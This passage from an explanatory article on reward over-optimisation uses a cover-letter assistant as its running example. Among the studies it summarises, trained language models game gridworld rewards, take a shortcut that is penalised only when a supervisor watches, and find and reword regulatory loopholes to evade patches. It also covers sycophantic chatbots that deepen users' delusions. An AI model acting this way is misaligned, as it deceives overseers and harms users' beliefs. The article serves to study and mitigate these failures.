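The curve is flat near its top, so with these numbers a company that stopped at 25 drafts would get 94 per cent of the possible gain with a sixth of the computation that 148 drafts need. It would also stay well short of the point where more drafts reduce the gain.

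For reinforcement learning the best fit was

R = d(α − β log d).

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the formula peaks at a distance of about 2.7 and returns to zero at about 7.4. It probably fails at distances very close to zero, where its slope is infinite. Its coefficients can't be compared with those for best-of-n, because reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence to achieve the same improvement. The same divergence can therefore mean mild optimisation by one method and heavy optimisation by another.

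Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 replies, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. They found that β fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, so a larger one could withstand more optimisation. Enlarging the model that wrote the replies from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly moved the peak. They attribute the downward bend mainly to extremal Goodhart, because regressional Goodhart with well-behaved noise can't make true reward fall.

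The "true" reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments was itself a model's score. If that gold model had scored flattery highly, flattery would have counted as a gain, so the curves don't measure the gap between what raters approve of and what is good for them. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart, in which a model deliberately manipulates the proxy, and warned that the curves might break down once models could do this. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that the agents behind July's attack on the AI platform Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to understand their scorer.

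### How much data supports how much optimisation

Gao and colleagues saw that more comparisons gave better results but found no clean rule for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible replies are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, any given prompt makes a share p of the replies relevant, and the developer has M comparisons and allows a divergence of K. No learner can then gain more than

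σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Since √K is d, the first term in the braces explains why true reward at first rises in proportion to d. The second term comes from counting replies. M comparisons can involve at most 2M replies, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the learner knows nothing about the rest. The largest of 2pM normal values grows only with the square root of the logarithm of 2pM. If σ is 1 and p is 0.01, the gain is at most 3.3 with 10,000 comparisons and 4.5 with a million, so a hundred times as much data raises the limit by only 37 per cent.

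A developer should therefore let K grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller K leaves some of the information in the data unused, and a larger K risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter model in the gold role, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, growth with the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak reward, while growth in proportion to M explained 57.1 per cent. Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0 per cent, and slightly better in two of the tests with noisy labels. The experiments are therefore good evidence that returns to data diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. They used no human labels, and they selected or reweighted replies from a fixed pool without retraining the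 model that wrote them.

Earlier work found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. Leaving out the reward model does not remove the proxy, because the comparisons are also a proxy.

### KL penalties and early stopping

The commonest limit in RLHF is a KL penalty. The developer subtracts λ times the divergence from the reward, and the best policy for the combined objective is

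π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(score(y)/λ).

If one reply scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other's rises by a factor of e^(1/λ). When λ is 1, that factor is about 2.7, so the assistant leans towards higher-scoring replies but still writes much as it did before. When λ is 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the assistant's original habits have little effect.

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty was no better than stopping training early. It made training settle at a smaller divergence, but at any given divergence it raised the proxy score without changing the gold score. A developer watching only the proxy score would therefore have seen an improvement that did not exist. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

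The penalty also measures how much the assistant's output changes, rather than how much harm the change does. If the assistant changes "Dear Sir or Madam" to "Dear Hiring Manager" in every letter, its divergence may rise a lot, although nobody is worse off. A disastrous change to one rare sentence may add almost nothing. A strong penalty will therefore block many harmless improvements and may still let through a small, targeted form of cheating.

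Early stopping is simpler, since the developer ends training before true reward falls. But the proxy score will still be rising then, so it can't show when to stop. Bai and colleagues' method of training reward models on separate halves of the data gives a warning when the two scores diverge, but it won't reveal a mistake that both halves contain. For the weekly assistant, the company could save several versions from each training run and ask a small paid panel to compare their letters, with the facts at hand. The panel only needs to find roughly the best version, because true reward changes little near its peak. If in doubt, it should choose an earlier version.

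### Several reward models and fresh labels

A developer can also make the proxy harder to exploit instead of limiting the learner. One way is to use an ensemble, a set of reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. The models tend to agree on familiar replies and disagree on strange ones, so disagreement is a sign that a score may be wrong. Suppose three models give a plain draft scores of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and give an odd one 0.3, 3.6 and 4.5. The odd draft has the higher average, 2.8 against 2.0, but a much lower minimum, so an assistant that maximises the minimum score will choose the plain draft.

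*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways of combining the reward models' scores: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. In best-of-n sampling, the plain average led to over-optimisation when a quarter of the labels were wrong, but the other two methods never did. In reinforcement learning, those two methods reduced over-optimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty.

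Training and running several reward models takes more compute than using one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduces the rise and fall of true reward with a different family of models, then tests a more efficient design in which three small scoring heads share one large network. This design did about as well as three separate models and needed one pass through the training data instead of three.

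Adding more models to an ensemble won't correct a bias in the ratings they all learn from. If most raters like flattery, every reward model trained on their ratings will score it highly, so there will be no disagreement to reveal the problem. Taking the lowest score also penalises good drafts for being unusual.

Fresh labels deal with a different weakness, which is that a reward model becomes less reliable as the learner moves away from the replies it was trained on. The developer can stop partway, ask people to compare the learner's new replies, retrain the reward model and carry on. Gao and colleagues estimated what this might be worth in reinforcement learning. If the learner covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, and each round follows the same curve, the final reward is

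R = d(α − β log d + β log k),

which is βd log k more than a single round would give. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and a distance of 7.4, a single round ends where it began, with a gain of zero. Four rounds would end with a gain of about 5.1. The estimate assumes that the coefficients stay the same from round to round and that the distances simply add up, and Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption. The benefit must also run out at some number of rounds, or a developer could make the reward as large as they liked by dividing training ever more finely.

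The weekly assistant already gets new labels every week, which should reduce its extremal errors. The new labels won't help with mistakes the raters make consistently, such as failing to notice invented qualifications. Each new batch of ratings also costs the company as much as the first.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits the learner to choosing from a set of ordinary actions. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. The designer chooses a base distribution, such as the actions a competent person might take, weighted by how likely that person is to take them. The learner ranks these actions by its proxy, keeps the best 1 per cent, and picks one of them at random according to their original weights.

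This guarantees a limit on harm even if the proxy is badly wrong. Let q be the fraction the learner keeps, and let c(a) be the harm from action a, which is zero or more. Since the kept actions have a total probability of q under γ, the learner has to divide their probabilities by q to make them add up to one. Every other action gets a probability of zero. So for every action,

π(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Multiplying both sides by the harm and adding up over all actions gives

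Σ π(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)c(a).

The sum on the right is the expected harm of ordinary behaviour, and with q at 0.01 the learner's expected harm is at most 100 times as large. If one ordinary letter in 10,000 contains a claim that would ruin the applicant, the quantilizer will send such a letter at most once in 100. That worst case arises only if every ruinous letter ranks in the top 1 per cent. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee scores better on the proxy.

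Best-of-n sampling has a similar bound, because a harmful draft can be chosen only if it is among the n drafts. With 100 drafts, the expected harm is again at most 100 times the ordinary level. A KL limit gives a weaker guarantee, because it restricts an average over all replies. If an action ordinarily has a probability of one in a billion, a learner could raise that to one in five, keep everything else in proportion, and have a divergence of only about 3.6. A quantilizer that keeps the best 1 per cent has a higher divergence, 4.6, but it can't raise that action's probability above one in ten million.

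Quantilizers also address a concern about agents that accept any plan above a threshold. Such an agent might build a second agent that maximises without limit, since that plan would meet the threshold. A quantilizer will rarely do this if people rarely do it, because the plan would have a very low probability under the base distribution γ.

The guarantee depends on γ, however. If half of all applicants exaggerate, a quantilizer that imitates applicants and ranks letters by approval may exaggerate nearly every time. The guarantee is also too weak where ordinary behaviour carries a small risk of catastrophe, because that risk could rise by a factor of 100. MIRI adds that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. This is partly because the factors multiply. A learner that picks from the top 1 per cent at each of three steps can make a harmful sequence a million times as likely. It could instead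 rank whole three-step plans and keep the factor at 100, but it would need a good supply of complete plans to choose from.

The drawback of this safety is that the learner never does anything better than the best hundredth of what people already do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, considers limits on how strongly an agent optimises when it acts, and rejects them as an inefficient safety measure because they restrict all of its planning, good and bad. This objection is strong for an agent that has to discover new proofs but weak for a writing assistant, since a cover letter as good as the best one in a hundred is good enough for most users.

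### Language models in safety gridworlds

These limits assume that the learner starts with some good behaviour, which excessive optimisation then spoils. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) shows that optimisation can also make a learner settle on bad behaviour before it has found anything better. The paper adapts the AI Safety Gridworlds, small puzzles from 2017, so that language models can play them as text. Several of the puzzles have an observed reward, which the learner receives, and a hidden one, which measures what the designer wanted.

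In Boat Race, for example, the learner should complete laps of a track but earns its observed reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. It can collect this reward by stepping on and off a single tile. Çağatan and Zhao trained four versions of the open-weight model Qwen2.5, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward, and all four learned to step back and forth. The two larger models reached an observed reward of about 22, but their hidden reward ended near 0. Completing laps would have earned about 50. Before training, all four models scored near the bottom on both measures, so the gap came from training.

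In another puzzle, Absent Supervisor, a short path crosses a square where the learner loses points only if a supervisor is watching. The trained models took the short path. The gap between observed and hidden reward was smaller for larger models but did not close, and the 14-billion-parameter model earned about 40 in observed reward and 25 in hidden reward. Çağatan and Zhao ran out of budget before this model had finished training on either puzzle.

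Several fixes, tried on some of the puzzles, had little success. Giving credit for single steps instead of whole games made no difference, nor did showing the model ten of its past moves instead of two. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the exploit. A small bonus for varied behaviour had no effect, and a bonus ten times as large reduced the output to nonsense. All the training runs also included a small KL penalty. The proposed explanation is that the models were competent enough to find the nearest source of reward at once and so never tried the safe route. If that is right, stopping earlier or sampling from the model's ordinary behaviour would not have helped either, because the models completed few laps in either case.

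Models with no training on the puzzles varied more. In Boat Race, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini fell into the two-tile loop in at least some games and averaged 12.7 in hidden reward, while a reasoning version of Qwen3 completed laps and averaged 48.4. The prompts did not state the goal, so some models may have failed because they misunderstood the task. When the researchers told another version of Qwen3 to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still less than half of the maximum.

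### Models trained against regulations

Exploits in a gridworld are easy to see and close. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when someone keeps closing exploits. They built 72 simulated settings with written rules, 32 of which came from real regulations that had once contained loopholes. For these, they removed the amendments that had closed the loopholes and trained a language model to score well under the old rules, without telling it to look for gaps.

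In each round, the model wrote plans, and a second language model worked out which actions each plan involved, simulated the results and scored them. When a plan succeeded through a loophole, the system patched the rules to forbid the loophole. Any later plan that violated a patch earned nothing.

One setting gave a traveller a point for every dollar saved on air fares and 50 points for arriving. The trained model's plan was to book a cheaper flight with a layover at the real destination, carry only hand luggage so the traveller could leave the airport there, and keep frequent-flyer accounts off the booking. The plan covered nine of the ten practices that airlines or regulators later acted against.

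Across the 32 historical settings, the trained model rediscovered 61.25 per cent of the loopholes that had prompted amendments, and 90.85 per cent of the strategies it found matched a real amendment. The next table compares these results with those of methods that search for plans without changing the model's weights. The synthetic settings contained loopholes the researchers had planted, and the fictional ones moved those settings to invented worlds.

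| Share of known loopholes found | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| One large batch of plans | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting with the patches | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search over plans | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |

Training helped most with the real regulations, which had several loopholes each. With the planted loopholes, simpler searches that left the model's weights unchanged did as well or better, so a developer can't avoid the problem just by not training the model.

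Liu and colleagues extended five of the historical settings from 10 rounds to 100, and the model was still finding new loopholes at the end, even though earlier ones had been closed. Its best scores mostly came early. Later plans often used the same trick, reworded to comply with the latest patch, because many patches had forbidden a particular description of the trick without blocking the mechanism.

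Limits on optimisation did not help much either. In three settings where the model normally found 70 per cent of the loopholes, less random sampling reduced this to 57 per cent, and using a KL term to keep the model close to the original changed little. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring rules by up to 20 delayed the first exploit but had little effect on the total number the model found.

These results come from a simulation with a language model as judge, although its judgments matched those of human reviewers in 93 of 100 sampled cases. The loopholes were public knowledge, so the model may have learned some of them in its original training. That makes the 61 per cent a poor guide to how many unknown loopholes such a model would find. The finding about patches is less affected, because the system wrote the patches during training and the model had to work around them as they appeared.

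If the company noticed that the weekly assistant kept saying users had led work they had only helped with, a patch would be a rule against the word "led". The next version might write "headed" or "drove" instead. The company's check of each claim against the user's CV is harder to get around because it targets the exaggeration itself. Liu and colleagues suggest training a model against a proposed regulation before it takes effect, to see what loopholes it finds. The company could do the same with a new scoring rule by training a spare copy of the assistant hard against it and having people read the highest-scoring letters.

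## Setting how fast and how strongly the loop corrects

A company can choose a good signal, limit how hard its assistant pursues it, and still get letters that swing between too long and too short. This happens when the company's corrections are too strong given how old the evidence behind them is.

### Correcting on old evidence

Suppose the weekly assistant's letters average 16 words too long, and each update removes a fraction k of the error that the company measured. If the measurement is current, the next week's error is

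e(t+1) = (1 − k) · e(t).

This shrinks towards zero for any k between 0 and 2. Above 1 the update overshoots, but by less each time. If the company has only the previous week's measurement, the error becomes

e(t+1) = e(t) − k · e(t−1),

which shrinks only for k between 0 and 1.

| Evidence | k | Start | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.5 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
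| Current | 1.5 | 16 | −8 | 4 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Current | 2.5 | 16 | −24 | 36 | −54 | 81 | −122 | 182 |
| One week old | 0.5 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 0 | −4 | −4 | −2 |
| One week old | 1 | 16 | 16 | 0 | −16 | −16 | 0 | 16 |
| One week old | 1.5 | 16 | 16 | −8 | −32 | −20 | 28 | 58 |

With old evidence, nothing changes in week 1 because the company has no measurement yet. When k is 1, the letters reach the right length in week 2. But the company is still looking at the letters from week 1, which were 16 words too long, so it removes another 16 words.

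Levin and May (1976), in *A note on difference-delay equations*, studied such delays in the context of animal populations. For evidence that is m steps old, the error dies away only if

0 < k < 2 cos(mπ/(2m + 1)),

a result that Matsunaga, in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, extends to systems with two variables. The upper limit is 0.62 for evidence two weeks old, 0.13 for twelve weeks and 0.06 for twenty-six. Harvesters who respond late to a shrinking stock can cause similar swings.

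Some of the assistant's harms take months to appear. If it rewrites too much, its users slowly lose the ability to write a letter alone, and the company finds out only through its quarterly test of volunteers. Suppose the test reflects how much the assistant was rewriting twelve weeks earlier. Even if the company cuts the excess by only a fifth each week, it will keep cutting long after the assistant has stopped rewriting too much. When it then sees volunteers struggling with poor drafts, it will reverse course and overshoot by even more in the other direction.

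To avoid any overshoot, k must be at most m^m/(m + 1)^(m+1), which is about 3 per cent a week for a twelve-week delay. At that rate, about 31 per cent of the original excess would remain after half a year. The company could instead remove half of the excess in one update, wait for results from the new version, and then remove half of what is left, which would leave 25 per cent after half a year. The second method is slightly faster, needs two corrections instead of 26, and bases each correction on evidence about the current version.

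### Learners that change their own data

So far, the assistant's actions have not affected the right length. But some learners change the outcome they are trying to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

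They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people live with a model whose parameters are θ. Repeated retraining fits each new model to the data that the last one produced:

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average loss on data from D(θ(t)).

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives back the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is measured on the data it would itself produce. Only optimality accounts for how changing the model would change the data.

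To see the difference, suppose the company forecasts that a user will want θ letters a month and sends her reminders in proportion to the forecast. She then asks for z letters, where z averages 10 + εθ, and the learner's loss is

θ²/2 − zθ.

If the data are fixed, the best θ is the average of z, so each retraining gives θ(t+1) = 10 + εθ(t).

| ε | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Eventually |
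|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 10 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 13.3 | 13.3 | Settles at 13.3 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 10 | 22 | 36.4 | 53.7 | 74.4 | Grows without limit |

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable point if three conditions hold. The loss must curve upwards by at least γ everywhere. Its slope must change by at most β for each unit of change in the model or the data. A unit of change in the model must move the data distribution by at most ε, where ε < γ/β. Each round then divides the distance to the stable point by at least γ/(εβ). In the example, the slope of the loss is θ − z, so γ and β are both 1 and ε must be below 1.

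*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that the guarantee no longer holds if any of the conditions fails. In one counterexample from Perdomo and colleagues, the loss is linear in θ, which lies between −1 and 1. Retraining makes θ jump between −1 and 1 forever, however weak the learner's influence.

### What the gap means for the people predicted

With ε at 0.25, retraining settles at θ = 13.3, but the average loss is lowest at θ = 20 once the learner's effect on z is included. Replacing z with 10 + 0.25θ gives an average loss of θ²/4 − 10θ.

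| | Forecast | Letters she asks for | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminders | None | 10 | – |
| Stable point | 13.3 | 13.3 | −88.9 |
| Learner's best point | 20 | 15 | −100 |

At 13.3 the forecast is accurate, but only because the reminders have already raised her use by a third. At 20 the forecast is five letters too high. The learner's loss is still lowest at 20 because the loss is (θ − z)²/2 − z²/2, which rewards getting her to ask for more letters as well as predicting her correctly. If the loss were only the squared error, (θ − z)²/2, the best point in this example would also be 13.3.

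A squared error doesn't always remove the gap, though. Perdomo and colleagues analyze a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast, and find the same two formulas as in this example, with the optimum further out than the stable point. The learner gains by making the coin more lopsided, because a lopsided coin is easier to predict. A learner that forecasts a person's behavior could similarly lower its loss by making that person more predictable.

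Neither 13.3 nor 20 reflects what is good for the user. She might be best off with the ten letters she would have written anyway, or with three she wrote herself. An accurate forecast is therefore weak evidence that a loop has not influenced people. Ordinary retraining stops at 13.3 because it treats past data as fixed. Whether a learner moves on towards 20 depends on whether its training rewards it for its influence.

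The gap can also be unlimited even when retraining settles. With ε at 0.6, retraining settles at θ = 25, but the loss that includes the model's influence is −0.1θ² − 10θ, which falls without limit as θ rises. A company that sees its model settle therefore can't conclude that a learner able to plan ahead would stop at the same point.

The theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data, so people respond fully to each model within a round and aren't affected by earlier ones. The loss of writing skill, however, builds up over months. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* lists later extensions to gradual responses, games, and data that shift for several reasons at once. The main result also assumes unlimited data in every round, and the version for finite samples halves the permitted ε. Perdomo and colleagues tested their results on real credit records, but they simulated how applicants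 would react to the bank, so the test can't show how large ε is for real borrowers.

### Patrols that follow the record

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies a learning system that changes the data it receives without changing the world those data describe. Police departments use such systems to decide where to patrol. Officers find crimes where they patrol, the department adds those crimes to the record, and the system uses the record to choose the next patrols.

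They model this with an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two areas. Each day someone draws a ball, returns it, and sends an officer to the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of that colour. If the areas have equal crime rates, each area's long-run share of patrols is random, with odds that depend on the starting balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every division of patrols between the areas is equally likely. If the rates differ at all, for instance 10 per cent and 11 per cent, the area with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols.

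Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with data from Oakland, California. They compared the area with the most recorded incidents, 609, with an area picked at random, which had 7. Estimates of drug use implied 3.69 incidents a day in the first area and 2.36 in the second, so patrols in proportion to drug crime would have sent 61 per cent of officers to the first area, but the urn sent all of them there. It also sent all officers to the first area when the researchers compared the two areas with the most incidents, although the proportionate share was 56.7 per cent.

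Reports from residents help because they don't depend on where officers go. If the department gives equal weight to residents' reports and officers' discoveries, the busiest area's share in that second comparison is about 60 per cent by the paper's formula, which is much better than 100 but still above the correct 56.7.

One proposed correction is to discard some of the crimes that officers discover. If officers spend 90 per cent of their days in one area, the department discards 90 per cent of the crimes discovered there and 10 per cent of those discovered in the other. With equal crime rates, the two areas then contribute equally, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. Weighting each discovery in inverse proportion to how often officers visit the area has the same effect without discarding data. The department can filter the records before they reach the software, so it doesn't need to know how the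 software works. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial system, predictions with this filter fluctuated noisily around the right proportions.

The model assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, residents report it at its true rate, and patrols don't deter anyone. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime, and their correction might fail if it does. For example, if residents of one area rarely call the police, their reports will understate its crime however the department weights the patrols. The study is also a simulation built on historical records, so it explains how a runaway could happen but doesn't show that one happened in Oakland.

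### Chatbots and false beliefs

A chatbot that agrees with its user can create a similar loop in that person's beliefs. Researchers at MIT and the University of Washington modeled this mathematically in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, February 2026). The user in their model updates her beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule, so any failure has to come from the evidence she receives.

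The user wants to know whether a claim is true, such as that vaccines are safe, and her belief in it starts at 50 per cent. In each round she voices an opinion, picking a side with probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth. With probability π it is sycophantic and gives whichever reply best supports the opinion she just voiced, even if it has to make up the evidence. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces at random. The user assumes that it is never sycophantic.

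Each report multiplies the user's odds by 1.5 in one direction, so twelve more reports for a falsehood than against it will take her past 99 per cent confidence. Although the chatbot has no goal of persuading her, a feedback loop forms because she voices the opinion more often as she grows more confident, and so hears more support for it.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π, and counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the falsehood. With an impartial chatbot this almost never happened. Even at π = 0.1 it was significantly more common. At π = 1 it happened in half of the conversations, because the user learned nothing about the world and followed whichever opinion she voiced first. A chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of her opinion, misled her less often at every value of π.

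They then tried two remedies:

| Remedy | Effect on false certainty | Why some remains |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot may report only true evidence | Less common, but still above the impartial level from π = 0.1 | It can choose which truths to report |
| The user knows the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how often | Much less common, but still above the impartial level for π between 0.1 and 0.5 | Moderate sycophancy is hard to detect |
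| Both together | Less common than for an unsuspecting user, but still above the impartial level from π = 0.2 | Selective truths are harder to detect than inventions |

The first remedy fails because two pieces of genuine evidence often disagree. When a claim is true, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of the two suggests it is false, so a sycophantic chatbot restricted to facts can usually find one that supports the user's mistake. An impartial chatbot would report a misleading fact only 40 per cent of the time. The second remedy works best against extreme flattery, which the user soon notices and discounts.

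Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal user as an upper limit on how well people could resist, which is right only for someone who hears about the question from nobody else. A real user may be a worse reasoner, but she also has friends, newspapers and doctors, which the model leaves out. These sources help more if she hears from them early. Once she has twelve more reports for the falsehood than against it, an impartial source of the same quality would need about 60 reports on average to bring her back to even odds, because only three in five of its reports point to the truth. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) models a related situation, in which the user's love of flattery, the chatbot's sycophancy and the quality of its sources create two points where her opinion can settle, one of them delusional.

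### What real conversations show

Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 cases collected by the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by chatbots. In two well-known cases, the users kept spiralling even after they suspected that the chatbot was flattering them, which fits the limited success of the second remedy. Experiments also suggest that agreement makes people surer of themselves. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues became more convinced they were right in a dispute, and *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites other work in which sycophantic models raised people's confidence.

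The most detailed evidence comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels agreed with the majority of human raters in 78 per cent of a test sample. Sycophancy appeared in more than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages, and delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of the users'. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Romantic messages may prolong conversations, or people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to turn romantic.

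In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used chat logs from 19 people to test whether users and chatbots influence each other. They labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, then estimated how much each side's earlier endorsements made later ones more likely. A model with influence in both directions fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot only echoed the user. The table gives the strength of each influence in log-odds, where one unit multiplies the odds of an endorsement by about 2.7.

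| Influence | Immediate strength | Turns until half is gone | Average over the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on her own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The user strongly affects the chatbot's next reply, but the effect soon fades. The largest influence overall is that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. A chatbot that stopped flattering its users could therefore still sustain a delusion by staying consistent with what it had already written. Chandra and colleagues' model leaves out this effect, because its chatbot responds only to the user's latest opinion.

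These logs can't show how much the chatbots caused the delusions. Mehta and colleagues didn't run an experiment, because provoking delusions would be unethical, and better prediction doesn't prove influence. Something outside the conversation, such as a sleepless week, could affect both the user's and the chatbot's messages. The participants were severe cases who chose to share their logs, and most of the conversations where the model was known were with GPT-4o. The results therefore don't show how often ordinary users spiral or how newer models behave.

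### Update size, update interval and outside data

The company should set a separate interval for each kind of correction. It can adjust letter length every week, because users react to length at once. It should adjust how much the assistant rewrites only after the volunteers' results for the current version are in. But if a version is doing serious harm, the company should withdraw it immediately and restore an earlier one.

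When the company has to act on old evidence, it should keep k to about a quarter of the limit for that delay. For any delay of one step or more, this is close to the largest correction that avoids overshooting, and it leaves some room in case an update is stronger than intended.

For a learner that influences its data, the right update size depends on which way people react. Suppose a traffic service forecasts a delay of θ minutes on a bridge, and drivers avoid the bridge when the forecast is bad, so the actual delay averages 10 − 1.2θ minutes. Starting from a forecast of 5, repeated full retraining gives 4, 5.2, 3.8 and 5.5, and the swings keep growing. If each update goes only halfway to the new value, the forecast settles at about 4.5 almost at once. Pooling data from the last two rounds also works here. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves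 that such pooling can widen the range of loops that are sure to settle, but its guarantee is narrower than the one for ordinary retraining when more than five rounds are pooled.

Smaller updates don't stop a reaction that reinforces the forecast. With reminders and an ε of 1.2, halving each update makes the forecast go through 5, 10.5 and 16.6 instead of 10, 22 and 36, but it still grows without limit. The company has to weaken the forecast's influence, for instance by sending half as many reminders. If that halves ε to 0.6, the forecast settles at 25. The company can find out which case it is in by sending randomly chosen users different numbers of reminders and measuring how their requests change.

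Data from outside the loop also help, but a small amount may only make a bad result stable. Suppose the company keeps ε at 1.2 and takes a quarter of its training data from users who receive no reminders and want ten letters a month. The forecast now settles, but at 100. If half the data come from such users, it settles at 25, and users who receive reminders still ask for 40. So the company should judge the loop not only by whether the forecast has stopped moving, but also by how the two groups' requests compare and whether the extra letters do users any good.

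The company should choose the outside group at random, as it does for its delayed comparisons. If its surveys reach heavy users ten times as often as light users, it should count each light user's answer ten times as much as a heavy user's, as in Ensign and colleagues' correction. Weighting cannot correct for people the company never surveys.

Weekly retraining is too slow to correct beliefs that form within a conversation, so the outside evidence has to arrive during it. When a user first makes an unlikely claim, an assistant could look up an independent source and show her the evidence on both sides. It could also assess the claim in a fresh context that leaves out its own earlier replies, which had the largest influence in the logs. Nobody tested this in those conversations, so a developer should try it on recorded ones before relying on it.

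## Removing the incentive to change people or the signal

The weekly assistant can raise its ratings in three ways. It can write better letters. It can persuade users to want the kind of letter it already writes well, for instance by telling them that employers expect ornate prose. Or it can interfere with the rating itself, perhaps by ending every draft with a plea for a thumbs-up. A simple causal diagram has one line for each, and an arrow means that one thing affects the next:

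```
draft → quality of the letter       → rating → reward
draft → what the user prefers       → rating → reward
draft → how users come to rate it   → rating → reward
```

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use such diagrams to find unintended incentives. By their rule, a learner can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. All three lines meet this condition. Whether changing the user increases the learner's reward depends on the numerical values involved and on how training credits rewards to actions.

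Suppose a user who likes plain prose would rate a plain draft 0.7 and the next three plain drafts the same. She would rate an ornate draft with a persuasive note about style only 0.5, but it would change her taste, and she would rate the next three ornate drafts 0.9 each. If training credits the first draft with only its own rating, the plain draft wins by 0.7 to 0.5. If training also credits the first draft with the next three ratings, the ornate draft wins by 3.2 to 2.8. The same choice about credit determines whether a learner that influences its own data stops at a stable forecast or moves on to a more self-serving one.

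### Hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) was an early study of this problem. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learner's own behaviour causes in its data. A news recommender can cause it by changing what its readers like or by driving some of them away. The shift can also be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes collisions rarer. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it were not there, and they showed that a routine change to the training method can reveal it.

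In one of their tests, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. The researchers set the learner to maximise only the current round's reward, so it should always defect, and simple learners nearly always did. Many populations learned to cooperate when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This selection favoured learners whose past moves had left them in a good position, even though no single learner was trying to increase its later rewards.

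Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each move, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs without selection, so selection was not the only cause. A learner that usually repeats its last move mostly receives a reward of 0 after cooperating and −0.5 after defecting. It can then attribute the benefit of earlier cooperation to cooperating now.

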